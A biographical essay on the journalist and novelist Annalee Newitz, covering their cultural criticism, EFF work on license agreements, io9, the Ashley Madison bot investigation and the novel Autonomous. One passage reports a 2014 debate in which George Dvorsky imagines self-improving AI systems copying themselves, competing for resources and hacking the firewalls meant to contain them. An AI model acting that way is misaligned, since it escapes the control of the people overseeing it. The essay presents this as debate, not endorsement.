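# Annalee Newitz: from a Berkeley doctorate to science journalism and fiction

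## How did Newitz move from a Berkeley doctorate to technology journalism and policy?

Annalee Newitz (born 1969) is an American science journalist, editor and novelist. According to the biography on their website, Newitz writes a monthly column for *New Scientist*, contributes to *The New York Times* and co-hosts the podcast *Our Opinions Are Correct* with the writer Charlie Jane Anders. They also edit *Starlog*, a science fiction magazine that returned in 2026. Their books include novels about robots, beginning with *Autonomous* (2017), and nonfiction on mass extinction, lost cities and psychological warfare. Newitz has used they/them pronouns since 2019, so "she" appears in older sources. They began their career as a literary scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, then wrote a newspaper column before taking a job analyzing software licenses for a civil liberties group.

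### Bad Subjects

Newitz moved to Berkeley in 1987 and completed a PhD in English and American Studies there in 1998, but much of what they wrote belongs to cultural studies. Scholars in this field closely read films, pulp novels, television and advertising, whether or not they consider the works good, to learn what they reveal about class, race, sex and power.

In the fall of 1992 Newitz and Joe Sartelle started *Bad Subjects: Political Education for Everyday Life*, a print magazine of left-wing cultural criticism. An early member who blogs as cbertsch (2004) recalls printing the first couple of issues on the press at work, then helping to get money from Berkeley's Graduate Assembly for photocopying. An editorial collective formed the following summer, and in the fall of 1993 the magazine went online through gopher, a text-only menu system used before the web caught on. San José State University's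 catalog entry for *Bad Subjects* dates the first electronic issue to September 1993, with Berkeley's English department as the address, and the last to 2017.

The collective wanted to publish political commentary that ordinary readers could follow and that avoided doctrine. It charged nothing, ran no advertising and paid neither editors nor contributors. When New York University Press published an anthology in 1998, the members agonized over selling anything. According to cbertsch, they removed the standard language from the publisher's contract so that every essay could stay free on the website. Newitz later wrote at length about contracts whose terms people cannot negotiate.

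Newitz co-edited *White Trash: Race and Class in America* (1997) with Matt Wray, another participant in the magazine. The title is an insult for poor white Americans, and the collection is about the two things the insult combines, a racial label and a judgment about money.

### Monsters at work

Newitz's dissertation dealt with monsters, psychopaths and the economy in American popular culture. In *Grads and Monsters*, the columnist Singh (2006) recalls driving to Berkeley in 1997, while Newitz was writing the dissertation, to get advice on an essay. He says he left with flow charts and a recommendation to read René Girard on violence and religion. The dissertation grew into *Pretend We're Dead: Capitalist Monsters in American Pop Culture*, which Duke University Press published in 2006.

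Newitz's shortest statement of the book's thesis is that "capitalism creates monsters who want to kill you." Christopher Moreman, a scholar at California State University, East Bay, quotes the line in a review that shares the book's title, *Pretend we're dead* (Moreman, 2010). He traces the idea to Karl Marx, who described capital as dead labor. In this view, an employer's machines, buildings and money are the product of past work, and they grow only by drawing in the work of living people. The worker ends up as an "appendage of a machine", half living. Newitz looks for this figure of speech in more than a century of stories, from Stephen Crane's Civil War novel *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895) to the films of the early 2000s. At the close, Newitz returns to the title, hoping for a time when such stories no longer mourn for Americans who "pretend to be dead in order to live."

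Newitz sorts the book's monsters into five types. Serial killers treat murder as a job and produce corpses as a factory produces goods. Mad doctors represent professionals who sell the use of their minds to employers and become alienated from their own thoughts. The undead represent the history of racism and colonialism, and half of their chapter is about the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. Robots and cyborgs are the fourth type, and the fifth is people deformed by the media industry, such as cruel producers and mindless fans. Singh picks out Newitz's reading of *Re-Animator*, a film in which severed body parts act on their own, as a good example of the method. Newitz reads the film through the work of F. W. Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory work down into separate motions, each for one part of the body.

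The robot chapter of Newitz's *Pretend We're Dead* is titled "Love Machines of the World Unite", after the Communist slogan about workers. Newitz stipulates that the robots in the stories it discusses are alive, or at least sentient, and so counts them as people. Their makers' programming partly decides what they will do. That puts their consent in doubt, because a robot that works willingly may be willing only because someone built it that way. Newitz then extends the comparison to the audience. Human workers are not entirely free to decide what they make or how they make it, and past experience has shaped their willingness too. Rebellion in such stories therefore starts in the robot's own mind. Williams (2006), in *PRETEND WE'RE DEAD by Annalee Newitz*, quotes a passage from the end of the book in which cyborgs "struggle to deprogram their corporate-controlled minds."

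*RoboCop* (1987), one of the films the book covers, fits this argument at almost every step. A policeman named Murphy is killed on duty in a Detroit where a corporation runs the police, and the corporation rebuilds him as a machine. An employee points out that Murphy signed release forms when he joined the force and is legally dead, so the company can do more or less what it wants with him. Its engineers wipe his memory, though not completely, and install a set of rules, including a hidden one that shuts him down if he tries to arrest a senior officer of the company. Memories of his family return, and by any ordinary standard he is a person again. But when he discovers that an executive has been protecting the gang that killed him and tries to arrest the man, he shuts down. He can act only after the company's chairman fires the executive, who then loses the rule's protection. Murphy has recovered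 his name by the end of the film, but he is still bound by the rule.

The chapter also refers to *Software*, an early cyberpunk novel by Rudy Rucker, a computer scientist at San José State whom Newitz had interviewed for *Bad Subjects*. Cyberpunk is science fiction about computers and the people at the bottom of a high-tech society.

Moreman complains that Newitz chose the chapter's evidence to suit its conclusion. He argues that if Newitz considers only robots that are plainly people, they will naturally look like people who have become parts of a machine. He similarly doubts that the whole book discovers much, because it defines its subject as capitalist monsters and then finds that capitalism made them. The objection holds if Newitz meant to describe robot stories in general, because many fictional robots are appliances, weapons or jokes. It is weaker against the narrower claim that when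 writers imagine a robot as a person, they keep giving that person an owner and a job. That claim could have turned out false, and *RoboCop* is some evidence for it.

He also asks why Hollywood, a capitalist industry, would spend money on films that indict capitalism, and finds no answer in the book beyond the suggestion that the media "are also infected." Williams, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Verbicide*, is more satisfied and credits Newitz with examining how the culture industry makes money from its audience's fears. That profit is probably most of the answer, since a studio can sell tickets to people who are afraid of their jobs without holding any view about where the fear comes from.

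Reviewers disagreed about the book's overall quality. D. Harlan Wilson's review in *Science Fiction Studies*, as quoted on the bookselling site Tertulia, called it "convincing" and "accessible", whereas Moreman thought it worked better as a set of essays than as one argument. Williams mostly wanted more of it. He was surprised that Newitz, a co-editor of *White Trash*, included nothing on the murderous hillbillies of *Deliverance* and *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre*, who live in economically abandoned places.

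### Techsploitation

By the time the book came out, Newitz had been out of the university for years. They had taught at Berkeley as a lecturer in American Studies. In *Nine years of everything*, Newitz (2008) calls the newspaper column Techsploitation the first "awesome job" they found after "fleeing a life of adjunct professor hell." Adjuncts are teachers whom American universities hire by the course or on short contracts, usually with no route to a permanent post. Newitz gives no details of pay or hours, and the phrase comes from a farewell column full of jokes, so it is better evidence of how Newitz felt about the work than of its conditions.

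Dan Pulcrano of *Metro Silicon Valley*, a weekly paper, gave Newitz a way out when he took them for martinis in San Francisco and offered them a job writing about the area's technology workers. Newitz responded in 1999 with a piece about programmers taking drugs and building things at Burning Man, the desert festival, which seemed to them the only event that captured the madness of the dot-com boom. Pulcrano kept them on, and their column later also ran in the *San Francisco Bay Guardian* and on the website AlterNet.

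Newitz's farewell column of July 2008 is the plainest statement of the politics behind the other nine years. Newitz had always thought that the left needed "a strong technical wing", and wanted to work out how a political radical could also enjoy gadgets. They conceded that plenty of engineers were libertarians, but believed that a sustainable society needs a "collectivist vision" and that people should use technology to form communities and to make it easier to help those least able to help themselves. A pure free market, they wrote, leads to a kind of "oblivious cruelty". They wanted good government without big government, and looked forward to the day when a better system would crush capitalism and nobody would die in the street of a preventable disease. They didn't explain how this would happen, and a short farewell is perhaps not the place to do so, but wanting to end capitalism is very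 different from wanting a decent public health service, and Newitz covers both in a single sentence without addressing the difference.

The ordinary weekly columns show Newitz's politics in more detail. In *Fake Future*, from December 2004, Newitz criticized the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who had predicted that the internet would dissolve individuals into a passive collective mind. Newitz replied that people online mostly talk to each other, play games and publish rants, none of which is passive. Newitz guessed that any trouble the internet did cause would come from too much individualism, and pointed to a short film in which news tailored to each reader replaces newspapers. That guess has held up well. Newitz's main complaint, though, was that worrying about virtual life is a comfortable distraction from war, health care and the environment.

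A 2008 column by Newitz on wiretapping, which is on the same page of the *Guardian*'s archive as *SF Stories*, is explicitly about power. Congress was about to give telephone companies retroactive immunity for handing customers' records to the National Security Agency. Newitz predicted that most people would have to make do with a "new privacy", in which anyone can see what they do and only the size of the crowd hides them. The writer David Brin had argued that universal surveillance could at least be fair, because it would expose everyone equally. Newitz rejected this entirely, arguing that governments and the rich would go on hiding what they did because they could afford to, while everyone else would lose the privacy they used to have.

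### New subjects

From 2000 to 2004 Newitz was also culture editor of the *Bay Guardian*. During that time, they spent 2002 to 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a Knight fellowship, which lets working journalists study science. According to a profile by the Knight Science Journalism Program, Newitz was at a "crossroads" before the fellowship. They had a successful technology column but wanted to write about other things. The fellowship let them "re-educate" themselves in biology and environmental science. One of their favorite topics was metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample, such as a scoop of dirt, to work out which species live there. io9's *Annalee Newitz Bio* lists the year's subjects as molecular biology and computer science.

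The program has an interest in telling the story this way, but Newitz's later columns support it. One from 2008 explains biology that a columnist who had stayed with dot-com culture would have had less reason to know. The British Parliament was moving to legalize embryos made from human DNA and cow eggs, and Newitz explained why anyone would want them. Stem cell research needs embryos, which require eggs, and few women want to donate theirs. A cow's egg that carries human DNA can begin dividing after a jolt of electricity and might yield usable human cells. Newitz added that the embryos might turn out to be duds.

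### "Dangerous Terms"

After the fellowship, Newitz worked for about a year as a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco non-profit that campaigns and goes to court for civil liberties in digital technology. Newitz's main publication there was "Dangerous Terms", a February 2005 white paper on end user license agreements (EULAs), the terms a buyer must accept, usually with a click, before using a program or device. Newitz (2005) warned consumers about six kinds of clause and quoted real licenses for each.

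1. Bans on public criticism. Microsoft's license for its SQL Server database forbade customers to publish benchmark results, meaning measurements of how well the product performs, without the company's written approval.
2. Consent to monitoring and automatic updates. The license for Pinnacle's video editor Studio 9 let the company install security updates that might "impair" the program the customer had just bought.
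3. Bans on reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to see how it works. Intel and Napster both had one.
4. Bans on using other companies' tools to inspect or remove the software.
5. Agreement in advance to future terms. Apple could change the iTunes agreement at any time, and a customer who went on using the store thereby accepted the changes.
6. Disclaimers of liability. Microsoft limited the warranty on Windows XP to 90 days and ruled out damages even if the product failed within them.

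The license of Claria, an advertising company, shows how a clause of the fourth kind worked. Claria paid to have its advertising program, GAIN, bundled with the free version of Kazaa, a popular file-sharing program. Anyone who installed that version also got GAIN, under a license that forbade removing it by any "unauthorized means". If the computer then slowed down, the obvious way to check whether GAIN was responsible was to use a packet sniffer, a common diagnostic tool that shows what a program sends over the network, but the license prohibited using one on GAIN's traffic. It also prohibited encouraging anyone else to use an unauthorized removal tool. Newitz read this to mean that, according to Claria, even recommending such a tool to a friend was "illegal". That word is a little strong, since breaking a license term is ordinarily a civil matter, not a crime. But few people who accepted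 the license could have told the difference, and a threat to sue would frighten most of them.

Newitz's broader objection was that end-user license agreements (EULAs) resemble private legislation more than contracts. Nearly every computer user faces the same terms, cannot bargain over them, and often cannot read them until after paying. Yet the terms take away rights and protections that the law provides. American courts had held that copyright law allows reverse engineering to make a compatible product, but most EULAs forbade it. Software makers also used a paragraph in the EULA to disclaim the large body of law that holds manufacturers of products such as microwave ovens responsible for foreseeable injuries.

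Newitz admitted near the start of the paper that several courts had upheld such agreements. The paper puts "contracts" in scare quotes and calls them dubious, but it mostly shows that the terms are unfair, and an unfair term can still be binding. EFF was then fighting over this point in a lawsuit, which its press release, *New White Paper Outlines How Click-Through Agreements Erode Privacy, Fundamental Liberties*, connects to the paper. The game company Blizzard had sued three programmers who built bnetd, a free server on which people could play Blizzard's games. They had reverse-engineered a protocol to make the server work, and Blizzard's EULA did not allow that. EFF was co-counsel for the programmers and argued that copyright law protected what they had done. The appeals court ruled for Blizzard later in 2005.

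"Dangerous Terms" relies only partly on the courts for its remedies. Newitz suggested that federal copyright and consumer law should override the worst clauses, and that consumers could sue under state law. A California woman had done so in 2003, against Microsoft, Symantec and several retailers, and the companies settled by agreeing to let people read the licenses before buying. The settlement didn't change the terms themselves. Public pressure had worked better in Newitz's example from 1999. Yahoo bought GeoCities, which hosted personal websites for free, and announced that it now owned everything on them. The users organized a boycott, and Yahoo gave them back ownership of their pages. But GeoCities users could see exactly what they stood to lose and could take their pages elsewhere, while most people who scroll past a clause about packet sniffers can do neither.

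Newitz also expected the problem to spread from products to services. Websites, games and webmail already bound people to terms of service through a small link at the bottom of a page, and Newitz thought it very likely that more services would use such terms to claim ownership of whatever their users stored.

Newitz left EFF in 2005 and went back to freelancing, including as a contributing editor at *Wired*. Newitz and Anders had founded *other*, a magazine of "pop culture and politics for the new outcasts", which ran from 2002 to 2007. The two also co-edited *She's Such a Geek* (2006), an anthology of women writing about science, technology and being a nerd. By 2008 the online publisher Gawker Media had approached Newitz about starting a site on science and the future, which became io9.

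## What did Newitz do as editor of io9 and Gizmodo?

Newitz was working at *Wired* in 2007 when the managing editor of Gawker Media approached them about starting a science fiction site. In a *Spotlight on* interview with the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*, Newitz recalls a long back-and-forth with Gawker's president, Nick Denton, over what the site should be like. The two agreed that it should treat the present as a science fictional age and "rekindle people's optimism about the future." Newitz, who had studied both monster films and molecular biology, also pushed hard for half of the coverage to be science and half science fiction, which they think of as "the cultural wing of a larger scientific project."

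io9 launched on January 2, 2008, with a staff that included Anders and Geoff Manaugh, who wrote the architecture blog BLDGBLOG. In February 2010 a blogger at *The Times* of London listed io9 among the top 30 science blogs, and by January 2014 it had more than 5 million readers a month, according to Locus. The magazine gives no source for the figure, which probably came from the site itself.

### The Singularity essay

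Newitz set out the limits of their optimism in a 2010 io9 essay, *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*. The Singularity is a predicted point at which technology, usually AI, changes so fast that nobody can foresee life after it. Newitz had once met a believer who claimed that eating potato chips after the Singularity would be ecstasy because people's senses would be so heightened. To Newitz, this was like the heaven taught in Sunday school, where everything people already like is better. They thought the claim was typical of the movement and showed a failure to imagine how technology changes a society.

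Newitz's argument rests on two historical cases. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria evolved resistance, and doctors now face infections that the drug helped create. Writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries expected machines to bring an age of leisure, but in mid-nineteenth-century Manchester, Friedrich Engels found that pollution and factory cities had wrecked people's lives. Newitz calls both penicillin and industrial machinery "Singularity-level" technologies. They solved terrible problems and caused others that their inventors had not imagined, so "the future isn't the present on steroids." Newitz advises readers to distrust any story about the future in which today's problems disappear and no new ones arise.

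The penicillin example is weaker than it looks. Newitz writes that the drug left people "just as vulnerable to disease" in the long term, but deaths from bacterial infection fell steeply once antibiotics arrived and have never returned to their old level. Resistance was not unimaginable either, since Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about it in his 1945 Nobel lecture. His warning fits better with Newitz's concession near the end that people can often anticipate such problems but plan badly for them while expecting paradise.

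Newitz's argument also doesn't fully support the title. They give good reasons to think that a transforming technology won't produce heaven, but a person can believe in the Singularity and expect it to be a catastrophe. If "Singularity" just means a change too large to see past, Newitz more or less accepts the idea, since they think it only a slight exaggeration to say that we no longer live on the planet of 1750. They also leave out the main difference between AI and their two examples. An AI system good enough at research could help build its successor, which could then help build the next, whereas penicillin can't invent a better antibiotic. Most arguments for an abrupt change depend on this loop, and side effects are no reason to think it won't happen. The prediction's resemblance to religion is a good reason to watch for wishful thinking, but it can't settle whether the prediction is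 true.

io9 published the opposing case in 2014. George Dvorsky, who wrote about the future for the site, had read a *Popular Science* article in which Erik Sofge called the Singularity a faith-based initiative, much as Newitz had. Dvorsky took exception and challenged the novelist Ramez Naam, whom Sofge had described as a skeptic. The result was Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

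Dvorsky argued that an "intelligence explosion", the term he preferred, needs neither consciousness nor humanlike reasoning. He imagined a growing population of expert systems, each very good at something narrow. Some would be tasked with improving themselves or designing better AI, and some would copy themselves and compete for resources. Together they would surpass people in many fields, at speeds and scales nobody could predict or control. He thought ability might go from zero to something "pretty damned high" quite quickly, but he was undecided even about that, and he didn't expect it to leap to infinity.

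Naam was sure that smarter-than-human machines were possible, but he thought they would be much harder to build than enthusiasts supposed, because most AI research had nothing to do with general reasoning. He also doubted that a machine could improve itself rapidly. For a large class of problems, called NP-hard, he argued that exponentially more computing power yields only roughly linear progress, and he noted that drug development had been slowing down exponentially too. He considered corporations a kind of superhuman intelligence devoted to their own growth, yet none had achieved runaway self-improvement. When he cited firewalls and spam filters as evidence that people can manage runaway software, Dvorsky replied that an advanced AI could hack them, and gave the Stuxnet computer worm as an early example of the danger. They agreed to drop the word "Singularity", Naam partly because it had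 acquired the quasi-religious aura that Newitz disliked.

Naam's point about NP-hard problems is less damaging than it sounds. These problems are hard to solve exactly in the worst cases, but engineers routinely get by with good approximations. The slowdown in drug research is better evidence, since it shows that a field's results can diminish even as the effort put into it grows. But neither man could say how much AI would speed up AI research, and their disagreement depended largely on that.

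Newitz wrote the essay in 2010, and AI has advanced so much since that the essay's warning about side effects has held up better than its title. By late 2026, general-purpose models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they did a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

### Running two sites

In January 2015 Gawker merged io9 with Gizmodo, its technology blog, and made Newitz editor-in-chief of both. Anders stayed on as editor of io9. The merger added io9's staff of 11 to Gizmodo's 22. Gawker wanted to coordinate the two sites' coverage, although it estimated that only about 12 percent of their content overlapped. Newitz left on November 30, 2015, to join Ars Technica, explaining that they had come to dislike managing both sites because it kept them from writing. The next month io9 became a section of the Gizmodo website.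 Newitz had still done some reporting while running the sites, the most widely read of it in the summer of 2015.

### Twelve thousand women

Ashley Madison was a dating site for people who wanted affairs. Women could message men for free, but men had to buy credits to message women. In July 2015 hackers calling themselves Impact Team broke into the company's network, and in August they published data on more than 36 million accounts. While most journalists wrote about the men exposed in the leak, Newitz wanted to know how many women were on the site.

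Newitz's first article appeared in Gizmodo on August 26. A data scientist had advised Newitz to compare the male and female profiles in bulk and look for anomalies. About 10,000 accounts had email addresses at Ashley Madison's domain, and more than 9,000 of those were female. Another 80,805 had the internet address 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to refer to itself, so someone had probably created them on a computer at the company. Of these, 68,709 were female, although about 85 percent of the database was male. This was decent evidence of fakery, but it covered only tens of thousands of the 5.5 million female profiles.

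Newitz then found three columns of dates and times that seemed to show what members had done after signing up.

| What Newitz took the column to record | Men with an entry | Women with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Last time the member checked their inbox | 20.2 million | 1,492 |
| Last time the member started a chat | about 11 million | 2,400 |
| Last time the member replied to a message | 5.9 million | 9,700 |

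In addition, 12,108 women had paid the company to delete their accounts, which only a real person would do. Newitz concluded that about 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles belonged to women who actively used the site. Newitz acknowledged that the women's data might be corrupt, or that many real women had joined, looked around and never returned, but still wrote that "roughly zero per cent" of the female accounts had ever shown any activity.

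In hindsight, the numbers gave reason to doubt that the columns recorded what members did. Six times as many women had apparently replied to messages as had ever opened an inbox, which Newitz explained by a prompt that invited members to answer all their mail at once with a canned reply. It is harder to explain why eight times as many women had paid to delete their accounts as had ever looked at their messages.

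Newitz also quoted a clause in the site's terms of service, under which some users were there purely "for entertainment" and did not want to meet anyone. Newitz had spent a year at EFF reading such clauses. A member who studied this one might have guessed that some profiles were not what they seemed, but he could not have learned from it that the company was making them.

The next day Newitz published a second article in Gizmodo, *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, which relied mainly on leaked company emails and has held up much better than the first. Managers called the fake profiles "angels" and requested them by country. One message from July 2013 lists 500 finished for India, with 298 photographs, and sets deadlines for the Netherlands and Portugal. Another manager told an employee not to reuse a photograph in different states, because travelling members might notice. Noel Biderman, the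 chief executive, complained that staff had built a "bureaucratic convoluted nightmare" when they could have hired people to write the profiles by hand. These emails show that senior people knew about the fakes and planned them, regardless of how many real women used the site.

### The correction

On August 31 the parent company, Avid Life Media, replied that a reporter had misunderstood the fields in the stolen data, but it did not explain what the fields meant. According to Reisinger (2015), in *Ashley Madison and women*, the company also claimed that women had sent more than 2.8 million messages in the previous week and that it had 1.2 paying men for every active woman. The ratio is misleading because it leaves out the men who used the site without paying. By then the first article had nearly 2 million page views, and the comedian Bill Maher had joked about its numbers on television.

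Newitz acknowledged the same day, in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*, that the company was right about the fields. Jake Perkowski, a software developer, and a Gizmodo commenter known as Mr. Falcon had read the site's source code and found that the three columns were filled in by the part that ran the bots, which the company called engagers. Each date marked the last time a bot had contacted that member. Women had so few entries because the developers had aimed the bots at men. The code also referred to 550 data tables, but the leaked database contained four. Newitz had assumed the leak included all or most of them. It held no record of what human members had done, so nobody could use it to count active women.

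Newitz had consulted two analysts about the columns before publishing, but all three inferred what the columns meant from their names. The only way to be sure of the meaning was to find the code that wrote to them. Impact Team had released the code on August 20, so Newitz could have checked before the first article ran. Once the mistake was discovered, Newitz handled it well. They named the people who had caught it, conceded the company's point and explained step by step how they had gone wrong. The second article now has a note about the misreading.

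The code was better evidence of deception than the original estimate. One column marked the 70,572 accounts that bots used, of which 70,529 were female and 43 male. The dates Newitz had misread now showed that bots had sent mail to 20 million of the site's 31 million men and opened chats with about 11 million.

The bots were crude. A fake profile sat idle until an engager program used it to contact a man. The program started at random times, so that the women wouldn't all appear at once, and chose its greeting from a list that included "hi", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". It had a few longer lines for men who answered, and Newitz thought it would then press them to buy credits. A separate program dealt with customers who had paid $250 for a "guaranteed affair". It seemed to hand them over to an outside "affiliate", perhaps a person paid to chat, though Newitz was guessing about that part.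 The developers had to exempt the engagers from the site's spam sweeps.

Newitz slightly overstated the case in calling the business "bots all the way down", because the leak didn't include human messages and so can't show what share of the conversations were fake. Several women had written to say they had enjoyed the site for years. Newitz also found more than 770,000 profiles of women seeking women, none of which were bots.

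### What the company and the regulators confirmed

On September 1, The Next Web (2015) judged the corrected findings no less damning, but pointed out that no data showed how often a bot had persuaded anyone to pay. Newitz soon found relevant data in internal documents. *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them* (Morris, 2016) reports that 80 percent of first purchases came from men trying to communicate with a bot. Nearly all of the men had to pay before they could message a woman, or a bot posing as one, though the figure doesn't prove that they wouldn't have paid without the bots.

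Ashley Madison admitted to the bots in July 2016, under new management. Fortune's *Infidelity Website Ashley Madison Is Facing an FTC Investigation* (2016) describes a report the company had commissioned from Ernst & Young, which confirmed that the site's bots had impersonated women. The company had shut them down in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014 and everywhere else by late 2015, although some Americans kept exchanging messages with foreign bots until then. The new executives put the ratio of men to women at five to one. Quartz's *Ashley Madison, the dating site for adulterers, is being investigated* still reported that only 1,492 women had ever checked their inboxes, almost a year after Newitz had retracted the claim.

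In December 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued the company and settled on the same day. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) counts 28,417 engager profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. That is well under half of Newitz's total, perhaps because Newitz counted every marked account in the database and the FTC counted only one year. According to the complaint, staff built the profiles from the details and photographs of members who had been inactive for a year or more. The FTC also counted 3.2 million female and 15.8 million male profiles from the United States, but not every profile belonged to an active user, and nobody has published a reliable count of the women who actively used the site.

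The company settled, so no court tested these allegations. According to FTC (2016), the operators paid $1.6 million to the agency and a group of states over allegations about the bots, poor security and a $19 deletion service that did not delete everything. The judgment was for $8.75 million, but most of it was suspended. The payment was less than 4 percent of Ashley Madison's estimated 2015 revenue in the United States, which was $47.4 million.

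### Looking back in 2024

Newitz returned to the Ashley Madison case in June 2024, after a Netflix documentary revived interest in it. In *This changes everything*, a *New Scientist* column, Newitz (2024) argued that the scandal was about bots more than infidelity. Kowatek's repost, *What everyone gets wrong about the 2015 Ashley Madison scandal*, has the longer version of the argument, in which Newitz calls the site a prototype for what Facebook and other platforms are becoming, places so full of AI-generated material that people struggle to find one another. Newitz cites the millions of AI-made images on Facebook and the Google search feature that told people to glue cheese to pizza.

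In the column, Newitz doesn't mention the withdrawn estimate and reuses a line from the first article about a future in which "every woman on Earth is dead". They write that there were "a few human women on the site", a claim that their own correction had given readers reason to doubt. They also describe the 11 million men whom bots had approached in chat as 11 million interactions. The real number must have been higher, because each database column kept only the latest contact.

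The comparison with today's platforms holds only in part. Ashley Madison built its own bots and charged men to answer them, whereas outsiders post most of the fake images on Facebook, and Google's advice about glue was a mistake that brought it ridicule and no profit. Newitz's point about incentives is stronger. A company that makes money whenever someone responds to something on its site has little financial reason to care whether it came from a person, at least until customers notice and leave.

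## What do Newitz's novels and stories say about robots and ownership?

Newitz started their first novel in 2010, while running io9, then put away a bad first draft to write a nonfiction book about mass extinction. Tor published the finished version, *Autonomous*, in September 2017. It is a chase story set in 2144, when companies can own people, both robots and humans, for a term of years. Much of Newitz's later fiction is also about what someone who builds or pays for a mind may do with it.

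### How indenture works

The robots of *Autonomous*, known as bots, have minds equivalent to a human's. They arrived in the mid-twenty-first century and cost a lot to build, so the law let a company own each one for up to ten years. Nussbaum (2018), in *A Political History of the Future*, gives the reasoning that a manufacturer deserves something back because, unlike parents making a child, it spends money to make a bot. Governments later granted bots human rights without freeing them, through the Human Rights Indenture Laws. These laws set out the rights of indentured robots and, after a decade of court battles, gave humans the right to enter indenture too. Nussbaum quotes the novel's justification: "if human-equivalent beings could be indentured, why not humans themselves?"

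If bots and humans are equals, the law ought to treat them alike, but equality alone doesn't determine whether it should do so by freeing bots or by allowing humans to be sold. In an interview with Wolf, *Annalee Newitz, "Autonomous" (Tor, 2017)*, Newitz said they wanted to "tweak" the cliché in which robot slaves rise up and enslave humanity. In *Autonomous*, humans lose their freedom without an uprising, because other humans apply to them the terms already written for machines.

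A right to sell yourself matters only if some people have no better option, and Newitz told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast *Mindscape* how they took the better options away. In the Free Trade Zone, which covers most of North America, anyone who wants to work, own a house or go to school has to buy a franchise in a city and then pay every year to keep it. Franchise holders get schools, health care and emergency services. Everyone else can "die or become indentured." The economist Noah Smith had pointed out to Newitz that being free from birth to live wherever you like is historically unusual, so they removed that freedom from their characters and found that indenture then made sense. Graduate school was another model. Newitz told Carroll that graduate students pay a university for the right to work there.

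The legal limits on indenture protect almost nobody. Owners extend the ten-year term, and few bots survive to the end of it. Most governments forbid owning a human from birth, but poor families can sell their toddlers to indenture schools, which train them to be submissive. One of the main characters, a young man called Threezed, grew up in such a school. Newitz and Niall Harrison, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, both call the system slavery.

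### Paladin and the key

Newitz built the novel around Paladin, a newly made combat robot who is "he" in the first half of the book and "she" in the second. A military branch of the African Federation owns her. She works for the International Property Coalition, which hunts patent infringers and has more or less replaced the United Nations. Her job is to help a human agent, Eliasz, find a drug pirate named Jack Chen, and Paladin and Eliasz torture and kill people during the search.

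In Lightspeed's interview *Annalee Newitz*, Newitz explains that autonomy in this world "isn't a program—it's more like a password or a key." It gives a robot root access to its own mind, the complete control that an administrator has over a computer. Without the key, Paladin runs whatever her owners installed, including programs called gdoggie and masterluv. She receives a temporary key for an undercover job among the free robots of Vancouver. It lets her read her own code, and she discovers that somebody programmed her to feel attached to Eliasz. Even then she doesn't have full control of her mind, because her owner keeps the backups.

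Paladin's body contains a human brain, which she uses roughly as a computer uses a graphics card, to recognize faces and read emotions. It came from a soldier who died before the soldier's employer had extracted the full value of the indenture. The bots who assemble her call the brain a "marketing gimmick", but humans such as Eliasz wrongly assume that it is who she is.

Newitz told Lightspeed that the story began with an open letter on AI from "Elon Musk and his friends." Newitz read the letter as proposing that people control an AI's every move and thought, and wanted to imagine the result. This account can't be quite right, because Newitz has also said they started the book in 2010, and the letter they seem to mean dates from January 2015. Paladin changed more than any other character in revision, so the letter may have shaped the later version of her. The letter also asked for less control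 than Newitz suggests. The signatories wanted research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that the systems "must do what we want them to do." This demand covers an AI's behavior but not its thoughts, though the difference would matter little to an AI that was a person.

In *Pretend We're Dead*, Newitz had already doubted whether a robot can consent to work that its makers built it to like. Newitz's answer in the novel is that families and cultures program humans too. Med, a robot scientist who has parents and has been autonomous all her life, works mostly with humans. Newitz imagines these colleagues repeatedly asking whether her opinions count, since she used programs to form them. Newitz considers the question insulting and thinks free robots are better off than humans in this respect, because they can open a program and change it, while humans can't simply delete a trauma.

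This makes a robot's freedom look simpler than it could be. Paladin may be able to remove any program she likes, but she has to choose with a mind that the other programs have shaped, and a robot running masterluv is unlikely to want to remove it. Humans raised in their parents' religion are in much the same position. But somebody designed Paladin's desires to make her a better product and still holds the copies, and another party's ownership of her programming is a bigger problem for her than the programming itself.

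### The work drug

Jack's half of the novel is about medicine and how drug patents push people into indenture. The patents last longer than a normal human life, and many jobs require drugs that improve health and concentration. People who can't afford the drugs can't get the good jobs, and their children tend to be sickly and end up indentured.

Jack is a former academic biologist who lives on a submarine and makes cheap or free copies of medicines for people who can't pay. She funds this by selling copies of recreational and lifestyle drugs, including Zacuity, a pill that makes people enjoy their work. The company Zaxy designed Zacuity to be addictive and relied on employers to control the dose. Jack's customers take it unsupervised, and some work themselves to death. An early victim is a student whose brain looks as if she had been addicted to homework for years.

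Newitz dates their anger about patents to 2004, when they helped with an EFF project against overly broad patents. They told Lightspeed that drug companies file secondary patents to keep medicines from becoming cheap generics. Many of the software licenses in Newitz's EFF white paper prohibited reverse engineering, the method Jack uses.

Patents and indenture rest on the same argument, that whoever paid to create something may control it until they have earned the money back. In the novel, the owners manage to prolong both. Neither of the main human characters notices the connection. As Newitz explained to Lightspeed, Jack knows that patents kill people but is "kind of clueless" about indenture, while Eliasz has seen indenture destroy lives and sees no harm in patents. This is the best idea in the book, because two people with real moral convictions each do damage where the other could have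 corrected them.

The novel's economics are less convincing. Harrison points out that the poor vastly outnumber the rich in the novel's world, so a drug company could often earn more by charging less to many more patients, yet only pirates try it. The history of HIV treatment supports Newitz here. In the late 1990s the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year, which very few patients in the worst-hit African countries could pay, and the price fell sharply after an Indian company offered generic versions in 2001 for about $350. Harrison also complains that nobody in the novel even regrets the lack of a system for pooling the cost of care, and this objection is harder to answer. By Newitz's account, the city franchises include health care, so pooling exists for those who can pay in, and it is odd that a group of radical scientists never talks about extending it.

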